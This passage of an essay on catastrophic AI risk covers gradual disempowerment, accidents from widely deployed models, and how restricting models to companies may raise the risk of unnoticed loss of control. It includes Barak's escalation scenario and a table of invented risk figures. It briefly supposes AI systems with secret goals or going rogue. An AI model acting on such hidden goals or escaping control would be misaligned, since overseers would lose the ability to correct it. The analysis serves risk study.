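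This criticism is right about the feedback but a little unfair about the opposition, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that each attempt to protect people in one area would meet pressure from the others. Neither side has estimated how strong the resistance would be compared with that pressure. Resistance would probably be strongest early on, while employers still need workers and governments still need their taxes. A slow change gives people more time to organise but may also alarm them less.

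The clearest test would come when AI can do most jobs more cheaply than people. If laws then kept income and political power widely spread for a decade or more, the argument would be wrong. If labour's 60 percent share of income instead fell lastingly and nothing replaced the lost income, that would support the argument.

#### Accidents in deployed systems

An AI system doesn't need secret goals to cause an accident. Barak warns that even bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful once people use AI where mistakes are costly. The basic arithmetic is simple:

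accidents = number of uses × failures per use

If use grows tenfold and each use becomes five times safer, accidents double. Airlines have done better than this for decades, carrying far more passengers with fewer deaths. AI companies could do the same, which would make this argument much weaker.

The average can hide a second problem: failures may happen together. A thousand hospitals with different software will rarely make the same mistake on the same day, but if they all use one company's model, a single bad update could affect them all. A catastrophic accident of this kind therefore requires both wide adoption and one developer's mistake, unless the system controls something so dangerous that a failure at one installation could be catastrophic, such as a missile warning network.

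### When one safeguard makes another route worse

Two people can agree on the total risk and still have reason to favor different safeguards. Suppose both put the total at 7.9 percent. One puts the risk from misuse at 5 percent and the risk from loss of control inside a company at 3 percent, while the other reverses these figures. A government is considering a rule that would keep the best models from the public and cut the risk of misuse by 80 percent.

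Barak thinks that under such a rule, failures could go unnoticed, because models that only companies and security agencies use have no outside users or independent researchers to spot problems. In the last row of the table, secrecy is assumed to raise the risk of losing control by half (all figures are invented).

| | Misuse 5%, loss of control 3% | Misuse 3%, loss of control 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7.9% | 7.9% |
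| Rule with no side effect | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Rule that makes internal failures more likely | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Counting the side effect, the rule still helps if misuse is the larger danger, but it makes things slightly worse if loss of control is. Nobody has measured how much secrecy raises the risk inside companies, and Barak works for OpenAI, which earns money by selling access. Still, the conflict he describes is real, because measures against misuse and foreign rivals tend to limit AI to fewer people, while measures against abuse of power tend to spread it more widely.

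Barak also describes how one response could lead to the next disaster. In his scenario, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and restricts new models to the companies that build them and to national security. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Barak offers this only as a rough outline, but he thinks that if AI turns out badly, a combination of this sort, which he calls a "hot mess", is more likely than any single cause.

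Better methods for making AI follow its developers' intentions would help against several routes, including accidents and loss of control. They would do much less about gradual disempowerment, because most people could lose their jobs and influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces that route from widespread use of AI to people being unable to afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection has to come after deployment, by managing how society uses AI and ensuring that people's needs are met. A government that prepared only for a rogue system would have little of this ready. British officials were similarly unprepared in 1939, when they had a million burial forms but too few blankets.
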